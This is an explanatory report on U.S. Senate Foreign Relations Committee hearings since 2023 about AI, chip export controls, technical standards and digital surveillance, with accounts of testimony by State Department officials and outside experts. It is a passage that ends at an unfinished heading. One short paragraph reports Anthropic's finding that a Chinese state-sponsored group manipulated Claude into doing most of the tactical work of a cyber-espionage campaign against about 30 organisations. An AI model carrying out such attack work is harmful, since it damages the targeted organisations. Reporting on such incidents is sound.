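# AI, emerging technology and China in Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings since 2023

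## The committee, its powers and its hearings on technology

The U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee oversees the State Department and American diplomacy. Its members write foreign policy bills, examine treaties and question the president's nominees for ambassador and senior diplomatic posts. They also hold hearings, where they question officials and outside experts who testify. Since 2023, several hearings have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), governments' use of digital technology to watch and censor people, and competition between the United States and China over advanced computer chips.

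Two Democrats, Robert Menendez of New Jersey and then Benjamin Cardin of Maryland, chaired the committee in 2023 and 2024. James Risch of Idaho, who had been the ranking member (the minority party's senior senator on the committee), became chairman in January 2025, after Republicans won the majority. Marco Rubio of Florida, a committee member in 2023 and 2024, testified before it in June 2026 as secretary of state.

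### What the committee can do

Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* lists subjects for most of the standing committees, and those lists guide which committee receives a bill. The Foreign Relations list has 19 entries, including the diplomatic service, foreign aid, treaties, declarations of war, the United Nations and, most broadly, "relations of the United States with foreign nations generally". AI, computing and semiconductors are not on it. The only technology on the list is nuclear energy, and the closest entry to general science covers scientific affairs "as they relate to foreign policy".

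Rule XXV also directs the committee to study national security policy, foreign policy and the related parts of international economic policy "on a comprehensive basis". That mandate is broad enough to cover a hearing on AI, even when a bill on the same subject would go to another committee.

The committee has the most power over treaties. No other committee of Congress reviews them, since the House of Representatives has no part in approving them. The committee also considers nominees for senior diplomatic posts, who must first submit a financial disclosure report and a signed questionnaire. Members can vote to subpoena witnesses and documents. All of this comes from the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations Rules of Procedure* (2025), which the committee adopted in May 2025.

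Under those rules, holding a hearing is much easier than advancing a bill. One senator is enough to take testimony. To send a bill to the full Senate, more than half of the committee's members must attend in person, with both parties represented, and most of those in the room must agree.

The committee divides its work further among seven subcommittees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, the Senate's rules do not set subcommittee jurisdictions, and the full committee generally does so. The Subcommittee on East Asia, the Pacific, and International Cybersecurity Policy (the East Asia subcommittee) has held most of the technology hearings below full committee level. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Subcommittees* page, it covers relations with China and its neighbours, as well as cybersecurity and space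 policy worldwide. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, chairs it, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is the ranking member. "Technology transfer" formally belongs to the subcommittee for trade and foreign economic policy, but the East Asia subcommittee took testimony on AI chips and export controls in December 2025.

### Chips, compute and standards

Developers train a large AI model by running vast numbers of simple calculations over a large body of data, adjusting the model slightly each time. The industry uses the word "compute" for the computing power needed to train a model and to run it for users afterward.

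AI chips are processors that do many calculations at once, with fast memory to supply them with data. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. It made its weaker H20 chip to comply with American limits on sales to China; its H200 is considerably more powerful. Developers link thousands of such chips in data centres, so the number and quality of chips that a country's companies can get roughly limit the models they can train.

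Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department writes the rules for AI chips and issues the licences, and the State Department is among the agencies with a say in them.

The United States also controls exports of chipmaking equipment, the machines and parts that American law and officials call semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. Some of these machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and others lay down, etch or inspect layers a few atoms thick. *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, uses "chokepoint" for the equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves. Equipment controls limit what Chinese companies can make for themselves later, in addition to the limits that chip controls place on what they can buy now. Dutch and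 Japanese companies make some of the most important machines, so an American ban does little unless their governments cooperate. Persuading those governments is partly a diplomat's job, which gives a foreign relations committee a reason to ask about chip factories.

Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together, as when a phone from one company connects to another company's network. Most standards bodies are groups of companies and engineers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, writes in *Warner-Blackburn Bill to Maintain US Leadership in Technical Standards Is Well-Intentioned* that experts who submit good drafts early shape the final text in these groups. Taking part can cost up to $300,000 a year for one engineer, by an estimate that ITIF cites. By contrast, the International Telecommunication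 Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, and ITIF considers it more open to a coordinated Chinese campaign for that reason. The worry in Washington is that China could write its preferences on privacy and surveillance into the specifications for new technology.

### Powers that belong to other committees

The rules of the U.S. Senate explicitly assign two of these subjects to other committees. "Export controls" is listed under the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, and "Standards and measurement" under the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which also has communications and technology policy. The Commerce Department runs the controls on chips, but bills about those controls go to the Banking Committee, which heard from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

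Among other Senate committees, Armed Services is responsible for military research, Finance for tariffs, and Appropriations for the bills that fund the State Department.

The committee is regularly notified of proposed arms sales, including missile sales to allies. The Congressional Record's *Committee on Foreign Relations (Senate)*, an index entry for 2026, lists such notices on 20 days between early January and mid-June. The committee has no equivalent role in decisions on selling AI chips to China.

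These boundaries are somewhat flexible. Senators can agree unanimously to send one bill to two committees, according to the Congressional Research Service, and any senator may introduce a bill on any subject. Ricketts, for example, introduced the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment.

The Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act is an example of the usual route. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in February 2024. Neither sat on the Foreign Relations Committee. The Commerce Committee passed it in July by a unanimous voice vote, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Blackburn Legislation to Reestablish U.S. Leadership in International Technology Standards* (2024). The bill dealt with AI and other "critical and emerging technology", the government's term for technologies it considers important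 to national security, such as quantum computing and biotechnology. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, would report to Congress on American participation in standards work, set up a web portal to help newcomers join in, and give out $5 million over five years to help pay for standards meetings in the United States.

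ITIF liked the bill's aim but doubted its approach. The bill as introduced let NIST spend up to $10 million on the meetings but provided no new money, so the agency would have had to draw on an already stretched budget. ITIF also pointed out that standards bodies avoid meeting in the United States because foreign experts have trouble getting visas, which the bill did not address. The Commerce Committee had the bill, but some of the problems ITIF raised were closer to the Foreign Relations Committee's jurisdiction. State Department consulates issue visas, and the ITU, the one body where ITIF wanted more direct government involvement, falls under the "United Nations and its affiliated organizations" entry on the Foreign Relations list.

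### What a hearing record contains

A hearing record is the published volume of a hearing: the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements, and whatever senators and witnesses add afterwards.

The chair's side invites some of the witnesses for a hearing, and the ranking member may call an equal number from outside government. A panel therefore reflects whom the two parties wanted to hear and is not necessarily a fair sample of expert opinion. Each witness files a written statement at least 24 hours ahead and then summarises it aloud, usually in about five minutes.

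Senators question the witnesses in turn. At the hearing of 9 February 2023, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Evaluating U.S.–China Policy in the Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), Menendez announced "5-minute rounds", which included the witnesses' answers. Rubio, then still a senator, spent half of his turn asking about the administration's vision of the new world order, which left Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman two and a half minutes to reply.

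Senators can also send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing after the hearing. In the February 2023 volume, these answers fill 51 pages, more than the 35 taken up by the transcript and prepared statements. An official's department normally drafts and clears the answers, so they tend to be blander and more exact than live speech.

Hearing records can include material added after the hearing, sometimes within the transcript itself. When Senator Bill Hagerty asked Sherman for the number of sanctions over fentanyl, she did not have it, and an editor's note directly below her reply gives the department's later answer. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), the volume for the hearing of 15 November 2023, includes a letter to President Biden dated 30 November. Anyone who quotes from a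 hearing record therefore needs to check which part the words come from.

The Government Publishing Office publishes the volume and gives it a number. In "S. Hrg. 118-308", 118 stands for the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, and 308 is a serial number. Under the committee's rules, public hearings are published unless the chair decides against it and the ranking member concurs. The rule sets no deadline, and the February 2023 volume came out in 2024.

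Closed sessions leave no such public record. Cardin said at the hearing of 30 July 2024 that the committee had held four classified briefings on China or Taiwan in that Congress, as well as seven hearings on strategic competition (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Strategic Competition with the PRC*, 2025).

### The hearings since 2023

The table below covers policy and budget hearings where the record shows senators or witnesses discussing AI, chips, controls on technology, or digital authoritarianism (a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor or control people). It excludes nomination hearings and hearings that discussed China but none of these topics.

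The full committee held two of the four core hearings, in November 2023 and July 2024. The East Asia subcommittee held the other two, in September 2024 and December 2025. The September 2024 hearing is recorded in *Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2024), and the December 2025 hearing has a web page, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025).

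The table also includes two general hearings on China. The first, in February 2023, touched on controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, at *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China* (2025), senators asked about TikTok, export controls and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model then in the news. The table is not a complete count. It has at most three of the seven hearings that Cardin counted by July 2024, and others in that series may touch on technology in passing.

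Five of the seven hearings in the table have a printed record. The committee's page for the December 2025 hearing has four written statements but no transcript, while its page for the November 2023 hearing, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2023), has both. A written statement, such as Mulvenon's *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), shows what a witness planned to say but not what senators asked. Press reports, including one by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, fill a little of this gap.

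The record for 2 June 2026 is even thinner. The Congressional Record index lists the subject as State Department funding and the conflict with Iran, and technology came up only in questions. Ricketts asked Rubio about controls on chipmaking equipment, in a clip that accompanies PBS's *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pressed him on sales of advanced technology to China, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *This wasn't just predictable. It was predicted* (2026). The committee's online archive, *Hearing Transcripts*, has transcripts from as late as 5 August 2026 but none for 2 June. Nine of the ten hearings in it from late March to early August were on nominations. The table lists the chairman for the last two hearings because there is no transcript to confirm who presided.

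| Date | Title | Held by | Presiding | Witnesses | State of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2023 | Evaluating U.S.–China Policy in the Era of Strategic Competition | Full committee | Robert Menendez | Wendy Sherman, State Department; Ely Ratner, Defense Department | Printed, S. Hrg. 118-245, with written answers |
| 15 November 2023 (core) | U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition | Full committee | Benjamin Cardin | Nathaniel Fick and Matthew Graviss, State Department | Printed, S. Hrg. 118-308, with written answers |
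| 30 July 2024 (core) | Strategic Competition with the PRC: Assessing U.S. Competitiveness Beyond the Indo-Pacific | Full committee | Benjamin Cardin | Kurt Campbell, State Department | Printed, S. Hrg. 118-563, with written answers |
| 24 September 2024 (core) | Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition | East Asia subcommittee | Chris Van Hollen | Laura Cunningham, Open Technology Fund; David Kaye, University of California, Irvine; Jamil Jaffer, National Security Institute | Printed, S. Hrg. 118-446, with written answers |
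| 30 January 2025 | The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China at Home and Abroad | Full committee | James Risch | Peter Mattis, Jamestown Foundation; Jeffrey Stoff, Center for Research Security and Integrity; Melanie Hart, Atlantic Council; Jennifer Lind, Dartmouth College | Printed, S. Hrg. 119-33, no written answers listed |
| 2 December 2025 (core) | Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership | East Asia subcommittee | Pete Ricketts (chairman) | Gregory Allen, Center for Strategic and International Studies; Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic and Hoover Institution; Chris Miller, Tufts University; James Mulvenon, Pamir Consulting | Written statements; no transcript on the committee's page |
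| 2 June 2026 | State Department budget hearing | Full committee | James Risch (chairman) | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Video; no transcript in the committee's archive |

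## Testimony from government officials

The hearing on 15 November 2023 was the only one with government witnesses that was entirely about AI. It came two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The State Department sent two witnesses. Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer and software executive, was ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy and dealt with foreign governments. Matthew Graviss, the chief data and AI officer, ran the department's own use of AI.

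### The case for AI diplomacy

Cardin, who presided, argued that discussion of AI had so far centred on the military and business, and that the State Department should lead on global rules for it. "It cannot be left to generals without diplomats," he said in his opening statement. He said diplomats know how to balance competing ideas, would press for privacy, human rights and fair elections, and have useful data, such as embassy reporting and United Nations voting records. He also said advanced AI models were 5 billion times more powerful than a decade earlier, but he gave no source and did not specify what kind of power he meant, so readers cannot check the figure from the record.

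Risch had two priorities. He wanted the United States to set AI standards with its allies, and to work out with them which sensitive technologies China would try to steal and how to protect them. He also wanted a State Department workforce that understood data and used it daily. He hoped data would counteract groupthink, but thought it would do so only if the department changed course when the evidence showed that a policy was failing.

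Fick oversaw two offices that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had set up with Congress: the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology. They covered subjects including AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, data centres and undersea cables.

He described three principles for their work. The United States should promote the benefits of technology abroad as well as managing its risks. It should work with other countries on research, standards and compatible regulation, because no country or company could do this alone. It should also stay active in international negotiations, because its adversaries would fill any space it left.

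The policy behind these principles began in July 2023, when seven leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. Fick explained that safety meant models should not return the most dangerous results, security meant developers should protect the models from attack, and trust meant users should be able to recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then drew on these commitments for a code of conduct with 11 principles. Fick wanted companies worldwide to sign up first and governments to build their own frameworks on the same base.

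### AI inside the State Department

Graviss said that his office, the Center for Analytics, had received more than 350 project requests in three years, and that staff had taken 62,000 hours of related training. The department used software to look for evidence of war crimes in satellite images of Ukraine, and to analyse United Nations votes before elections and resolutions. At the 2022 climate summit, a data scientist on the American delegation modelled other countries' proposals during the talks. Graviss said this had strengthened the American position, but he did not name any term of the final agreement that changed as a result.

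In his written answers, Graviss added that the climate team had cut the time to produce briefing material on 190 countries from nine hours to nine seconds. He also planned to use generative AI to search more than 60 million diplomatic cables. When Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked how AI would speed up visas and passports, Graviss replied that the passport office was not using it.

One of Graviss's figures differs between his spoken and written testimony. By law, the department must review old classified cables by a deadline, after which any it has missed are automatically declassified. Staff had always done this by hand. Graviss told the senators that machine learning now did the work with over 97 percent accuracy and reduced human effort by 60 percent. In his prepared statement, he wrote that the model had been over 97 percent accurate in testing and over 60 percent faster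 than manual review alone, even counting the time for human oversight.

If a batch of cables takes 1,000 hours to review by hand, cutting the effort by 60 percent leaves 400 hours. If staff work 60 percent faster, they review 1.6 times as many cables per hour and finish the batch in 625 hours, a saving of 37.5 percent. "Faster" could also mean that the total time fell by 60 percent, which would match the spoken version if Graviss was counting hours of work rather than days from start to finish. The record does not show which he meant.

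The accuracy figure should also be read with care. The model marks each cable for declassification, continued classification or review by a person. Graviss did not give the size of the test or the share of cables sent for review, and a model can score very well if all the hard cases go to a person. He also did not separate secrets wrongly released from harmless cables wrongly withheld. If 97 of every 100 cables were harmless, a program that released everything would also be 97 percent accurate. The testimony is decent evidence that the tool did well in a trial, but weak evidence of how much work it saved afterwards. Graviss wrote that it saved thousands of staff-hours a year but gave no breakdown.

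### Rules for countries that ignore them

Cardin first asked how voluntary standards could restrain China, Russia or North Korea. Fick answered that the United States could innovate faster than its rivals and use export controls to keep the most advanced chips from them. He said it could also build a broad coalition around norms of responsible behaviour, which would give it the moral authority to criticise governments that broke them.

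Risch doubted that norms would do much, since Russia had ignored the United Nations' most basic rule by attacking a neighbour. Fick said he had no illusions about this. He told Risch that controlling access to software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". North Korea had built nuclear weapons while poor, isolated and under sanctions, and advanced software was much easier to develop. His answer helps explain why he put so much weight on chips, which are physical goods that officials have some chance of stopping.

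Neither senator secured a new penalty for countries that broke the rules. Cardin said that Congress had often turned to sanctions when administrations were slow to act, and that the committee would wait for the department's recommendations.

Menendez asked about the narrower danger that a government might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Biden was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that day, and the press had reported a possible pledge on the subject. Fick said that a human must be involved in the use of any lethal system, and cited an international political declaration on military AI. When Menendez asked how anyone would enforce such an agreement, Fick said that was the right question and referred him to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

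### Cyberattacks, China and Europe

In his opening statement, Risch asked how AI would change cyberattacks and what Fick's bureau was doing about it. Fick never answered directly, and Risch used his turn for questions to ask about enforcement. Fick was more precise about ordinary cybersecurity, describing NATO's new arrangements for helping members during a cyber incident and a plan with Australia to lay trusted undersea cables to Pacific islands, followed by secure data centres.

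Fick agreed with John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, that Chinese theft of AI technology was a real threat, and pointed to the companies' commitments to test their models' security and disclose the results. Barrasso also asked whether TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, was feeding Americans' data to Chinese AI systems. Fick mentioned the ban on TikTok on federal devices but offered no evidence either way.

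Fick said much more about Europe. Ricketts asked whether the European Union's AI Act, then in its final negotiations, would hold back American companies. Fick raised three objections: the act had been drafted before ChatGPT, it would hinder police cooperation on tools such as facial recognition, and it did not protect intellectual property well enough. He also listed recent meetings where he had raised them, including one with President Emmanuel Macron of France.

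In written questions, Cardin asked whether China, given its surveillance of Uyghurs and Tibetans, should have attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier. Fick replied that the British had chosen the guests, and that it helped the United States to have China endorse a declaration that mentioned human rights. He also acknowledged that the lack of a comprehensive national privacy law "remains a key challenge" when American diplomats ask other countries for commitments on data.

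Schatz asked whether a legal requirement to label AI-generated content would help American diplomacy. Fick described the voluntary commitments and the executive order but did not say whether it would. Schatz also asked where American efforts against internet shutdowns had succeeded. Fick described a coalition of 38 governments that supports internet freedom, but did not name a country where pressure had prevented a shutdown.

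Menendez said he would submit a question about the people who label images to train AI, some of whom earn as little as $1 an hour, and Cardin said he wanted to see the reply. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee volume contains no answer to that question, only written answers to Cardin, Coons and Schatz.

### The dispute over digital trade

The clearest sign of disagreement inside the administration came from a question about trade. Under presidents of both parties, the United States had argued for international rules that let data move freely across borders. It had also opposed requirements that companies keep data inside a country (data localisation) or reveal their source code. Shortly before the hearing, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) stopped pursuing these aims in World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on electronic commerce.

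Van Hollen asked Fick whether USTR had consulted him. "I read about the decision in the press, Senator," Fick replied. Van Hollen then asked if the decision undermined the open internet that Fick's bureau promoted. Fick said only that the department supported the free flow of data everywhere it worked. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, later asked whether the United States should make digital trade a priority in its negotiations, and Fick said yes.

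The department's written answers were more guarded. When Cardin asked how the decision affected his diplomacy, Fick restated American support for data flows and privacy but did not mention any effect. Coons asked whether the decision reflected a consensus among government agencies. Fick did not say, but promised to keep working with other agencies and to take part "vigorously" in the WTO talks. The written answers omit that Fick, the ambassador for digital policy, had learned of the decision from the news. In his spoken reply, he did not say whether USTR had consulted someone else at the State Department.

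Van Hollen submitted for the record a letter to Biden about this decision, dated 30 November 2023. At the hearing, he described the letter as the work of a group that included him. He argued that localisation rules help authoritarian governments spy on their people and find dissenters, because the rules keep data within those governments' reach. He also thought the reversal weakened American efforts against forced technology transfer and damaged the country's credibility. Van Hollen belonged to the president's party, so the letter cannot be attributed to ordinary partisan opposition. In its answers, the department touched on the opposing case when it mentioned governments' ability to "enforce laws and advance policies in the public interest". A country that accepts binding rules on data has less room to regulate technology companies later.

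### July 2024: surveillance exports and the Gulf

Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell testified on 30 July 2024 about competition with China beyond Asia and the Pacific. Most of the hearing was about Ukraine, development finance and embassies without ambassadors, but Campbell called technology the best vehicle for building partnerships, and several senators questioned him about that idea.

Schatz said that China was exporting facial recognition to countries such as Ecuador, Kenya and Pakistan, where it helped governments repress their people. He asked what the United States could offer instead, since it would hardly sell a competing tool for repression. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript, Campbell said that China's offer appeals to vulnerable ruling groups because Beijing supports them, helps their police protect them from threats at home and supplies the technology.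 Schatz called this a "pretty good value proposition" for the rulers. Campbell answered that the model was often unpopular with the public and that the United States could work with local groups to challenge it. He admitted that he had no perfect answer for every country and did not name a programme aimed at surveillance technology.

The Gulf states posed a different problem because they wanted American AI and could pay for it. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, complained that Saudi Arabia had invested heavily in a leading Chinese AI company while seeking a security guarantee from Washington. Van Hollen brought up a partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. He wanted Gulf countries to choose American suppliers but worried that those countries would pass secrets to China. Campbell said that the United States usually avoids making countries choose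 sides, but that when it offers its best technology or a promise of protection, "it is a binary choice".

That was a clear statement of policy, but it included no terms. Risch later asked the department in writing to detail the steps the two governments were taking to protect American technology in the G42 deal. Campbell did not list the steps. He replied that talks had been constructive and covered steps the Emirates "must take", and that export controls reduced the risk.

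Cardin received a similar response when he asked how the department weighed democracy and human rights in choosing foreign partners for money connected to the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chipmaking. Campbell wrote that it looked at a partner's commitment to diverse supply chains and to keeping chips from "malign end uses", but did not mention democracy or human rights.

### June 2026: Rubio on chips, allies and jobs

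*State Department Senate Budget Hearing*, a transcript by the commercial transcription company Rev, supplies much of what is missing from the official record for 2 June 2026. Risch opened the hearing, and most of it was about Iran. The main exchange on AI lasted about five minutes.

Ricketts told Rubio that China had so far failed to make high-end chips despite spending billions of dollars. He credited controls on chipmaking equipment, but said that allies' weaker rules let foreign companies sell China tools that American companies could not. Rubio agreed that the controls were critical, especially for the most advanced equipment rather than the kind used for older chips. Asked whether allies should follow the same standards as American companies, he said "that's our hope", and noted that companies everywhere want to sell to a market as large as China's. Ricketts then asked him to support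 the MATCH Act, his bill on the subject, but moved on before Rubio could respond, so Rubio did not state the administration's position on the bill.

Rubio's main answer on allies was Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to finished chips. He said that 13 or 14 countries had joined, including the United States. Barrasso added that Sweden had signed in March, the first European Union member to do so. By 2026 the department had thus built a new group, which was a different approach from the one Fick had described in 2023. When Young asked him then whether the department would create a new forum for AI or use the ones it had, Fick said that he and Blinken preferred existing alliances and did not want new secretariats and meetings.

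Rubio also raised AI's effect on jobs, which Ricketts had not asked about. He said AI would eliminate some white-collar jobs and that the resulting political pressure could destabilise societies around the world. He urged the Senate to start thinking about the problem, but proposed no policy.

Sales of AI chips to China got less attention in the main rounds of questions. Van Hollen said that President Trump had lifted restrictions on sophisticated chips and come back from Beijing with nothing in return. This was one charge in a long list, and his question was about Cuba. Rubio said he disagreed with most of the list and answered the question about Cuba.

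Rubio told Hagerty that economic bureaus used to work apart from the embassies, but that under the 2025 reorganisation regional bureaus and ambassadors led on economic diplomacy. His example of technology work in the field was an agreement with the Philippines to use a site of about 4,000 acres for AI and other high-tech projects. He did not mention either of the offices that Fick had led. Rubio credited Pax Silica to Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, whose nomination had come before the committee in 2025. He spoke of technology mostly as part of economic policy, whereas Fick had presented it in 2023 as a field that needed its own bureau and special envoy.

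### Following the money

In November 2023, Fick told the committee that the department had committed $15 million to using AI for development goals such as reducing poverty, and that private investors had added several times as much. In his written answer to Cardin, he said more cautiously that the department would "work with Congress to provide" the $15 million, and that it expected to set aside at least $7.5 million over five years from a programme his bureau managed.

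Eight months later, Cardin asked Campbell whether developing countries would turn to China for AI, as many had turned to the Chinese company Huawei for telephone networks. In a written reply, Campbell cited a new Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, through which companies and the department had committed a combined $100 million. He did not say how much of the money was public or how much had been spent. He also credited the department with leading the United Nations General Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI and development in March 2024.

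The resolution is public, and budget documents can show whether the department paid its share of the $100 million. It is much harder to establish whether these efforts made any country less likely to buy Chinese AI, and Campbell did not name one that had changed its plans.

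## Testimony from outside experts and companies

Three outside witnesses testified to the East Asia subcommittee on 24 September 2024 about governments that censor the internet and spy on their critics. Laura Cunningham ran the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that Congress funds to support tools against censorship. David Kaye, a law professor, had been the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression. Jamil Jaffer, a former committee staff member, headed the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school and was a venture partner at Paladin Capital Group, an investment firm.

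Cunningham asked for more spending on tools such as virtual private networks, which let people reach blocked websites. Her fund already supplied them to over 45 million people a month, and it stood to gain from a bigger budget. She also wanted activists in different countries to share what they learned about attacks, so that expensive spyware would stop working within days instead of years.

She wrote that at least 22 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove speech their governments disliked. Her two statements in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee volume differ on her main figure about China. She told senators that more than 110 countries had received information-control technology from China or Russia, but in writing she also counted countries that had only imitated the two or taken training from them.

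Kaye focused on commercial spyware, which can give a government access to everything on a person's phone. He suggested that Congress write President Biden's executive order on spyware into law and help victims sue foreign governments in American courts. He accused China and Russia of using United Nations negotiations to rewrite the norms for the internet, and urged senators to speak out against a cybercrime convention that Russia first proposed.

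Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that rules would restrain such governments and thought the answer was to have better technology than theirs. Kaye saw early signs that American sanctions and other measures were working. Cunningham said that relying on technology or norms alone would fail (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

### December 2025: a panel against chip sales

By the hearing of 2 December 2025, the subcommittee had a new chairman, Ricketts, and a narrower subject, China's AI industry and the chips it needs. *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*, from Senator Chris Coons's office, contains the text of his opening statement. Press accounts by MeriTalk and the Indian news agency IANS (*US sees India as key AI partner amid growing China challenge*) cover Ricketts's remarks and the witnesses' spoken answers, but neither attributes a question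 to a particular senator.

Ricketts compared the contest to the space race, but with a less obvious finish line. He said it was "essential" to deny China advanced AI chips. Coons agreed and called chips "our sole competitive critical advantage in AI", since China was ahead on energy and talent. He cited testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year. American and allied companies made more than 10 million. Coons also announced the SAFE Chips Act, a bill with Ricketts that would write the existing limits on chip sales into law.

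All four witnesses opposed selling China either the H200 or Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips, according to IANS.

### What the controls prevented

Gregory Allen worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and had spent three years in the Defense Department's AI office. He wrote that if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced chips, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would build the first cluster of a million AI chips. He put this more strongly at the hearing, saying that without the controls the largest data centres "would already be in China".

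His evidence makes it fairly safe to draw a more modest conclusion, that the controls slowed DeepSeek and Tencent down. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Liang also estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, because they had to train large models on a weakened Nvidia chip. A Tencent executive called the shortage of chips and computing resources the "most severe problem" in May 2025. Their statements support this conclusion because both wanted the chips and could not get enough of them.

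China might have built the first million-chip cluster, but Allen's figures do not make that the likelier outcome. At the prices he gave, $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. He did not name a Chinese company that had planned such a cluster or could have financed it. He expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026.

Allen's account of Huawei is more convincing because it follows one product. In 2019, Huawei brought out an AI chip, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, that used 7-nanometre technology, then among the most advanced. Nvidia did not have a 7-nanometre AI chip until a year later. In 2020, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could not meet demand from Chinese agencies under orders to replace foreign technology. Allen said Nvidia was one of the main beneficiaries.

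Allen thought the controls on chipmaking equipment mattered most. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns, in 2018 but never received it. Allen wrote that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. He told senators that China could design decent chips but not make them, and asked for broader equipment controls.

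### Anthropic's complaint and its requests

Tarun Chhabra was head of national security at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution. He had worked in Biden's White House but criticized the administration for moving too slowly. He wrote that its agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on chipmaking equipment came too late and covered too little to stop China from stockpiling. Still, he said export controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI.

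Chhabra called chips and the tools to make them the most important factor the United States could control. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that the American side probably made about 100 times as many. The testimony he cited for this included Lutnick's numbers, which give a ratio closer to 50. China's strength was electricity. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase.

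He had four requests:

- keep Blackwell-class and H200-class chips out of China;
- bring allies' equipment controls up to the American level and extend them to the whole country, so that Chinese factories could not keep getting parts and repairs;
- restrict Chinese companies' remote access to computing power and to the most advanced American models;
- agree voluntary standards for "trusted AI" with allies, starting with safety tests before release and published results.

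Anthropic had a commercial interest in most of these requests. It competes with Chinese developers and buys AI chips, so it could benefit if fewer chips went to those developers. In September 2025 it had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and lost customers as a result. A law extending that restriction to the whole sector would make its American rivals give up such customers too. Chhabra also expected the trusted AI standards to make allied markets prefer American models. The company's interest doesn't make his figures wrong, and he took most of them from government or press sources.

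His most striking example was Anthropic's investigation of a cyber-espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had manipulated Claude into doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. The case is a strong argument for controlling who can use American models, but a weaker one for chip controls, since the attackers used an American company's model and did not need their own chips.

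### Electricity, talent and the lead in chips

Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, testified that the United States had a large lead over China in computing power, that China had a large lead in electricity, and that the American lead in skilled people was "deteriorating dangerously".

For chips, Miller relied on a review of published estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The median estimates put China's capacity to make the most advanced chips at less than 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027. He then described China as having access to only 5 percent of the world's AI compute. But Chinese companies' share of usable compute could be well above their share of production because, as Miller acknowledged elsewhere in his statement, they also use chips that they imported earlier, smuggled in or rent in data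 centres abroad.

American data centres used about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, and the Energy Department thought this could reach 12 percent by 2028. Large data centres in Virginia reportedly faced waits of up to seven years for a grid connection. By some analyses, China could have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030.

According to 2023 figures, 18 percent of the world's leading AI researchers came from the United States and 42 percent worked there, while 47 percent came from China and 28 percent worked there. Miller argued that the flow of researchers to the United States was dwindling as Beijing discouraged them from leaving and Washington did less to attract them. He asked Congress to help American companies recruit foreign experts and to speed up permits for power plants and grid connections. He also opposed large-scale sales of advanced chips to China and said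 the equipment controls still had "real gaps".

### The Chinese military's chips

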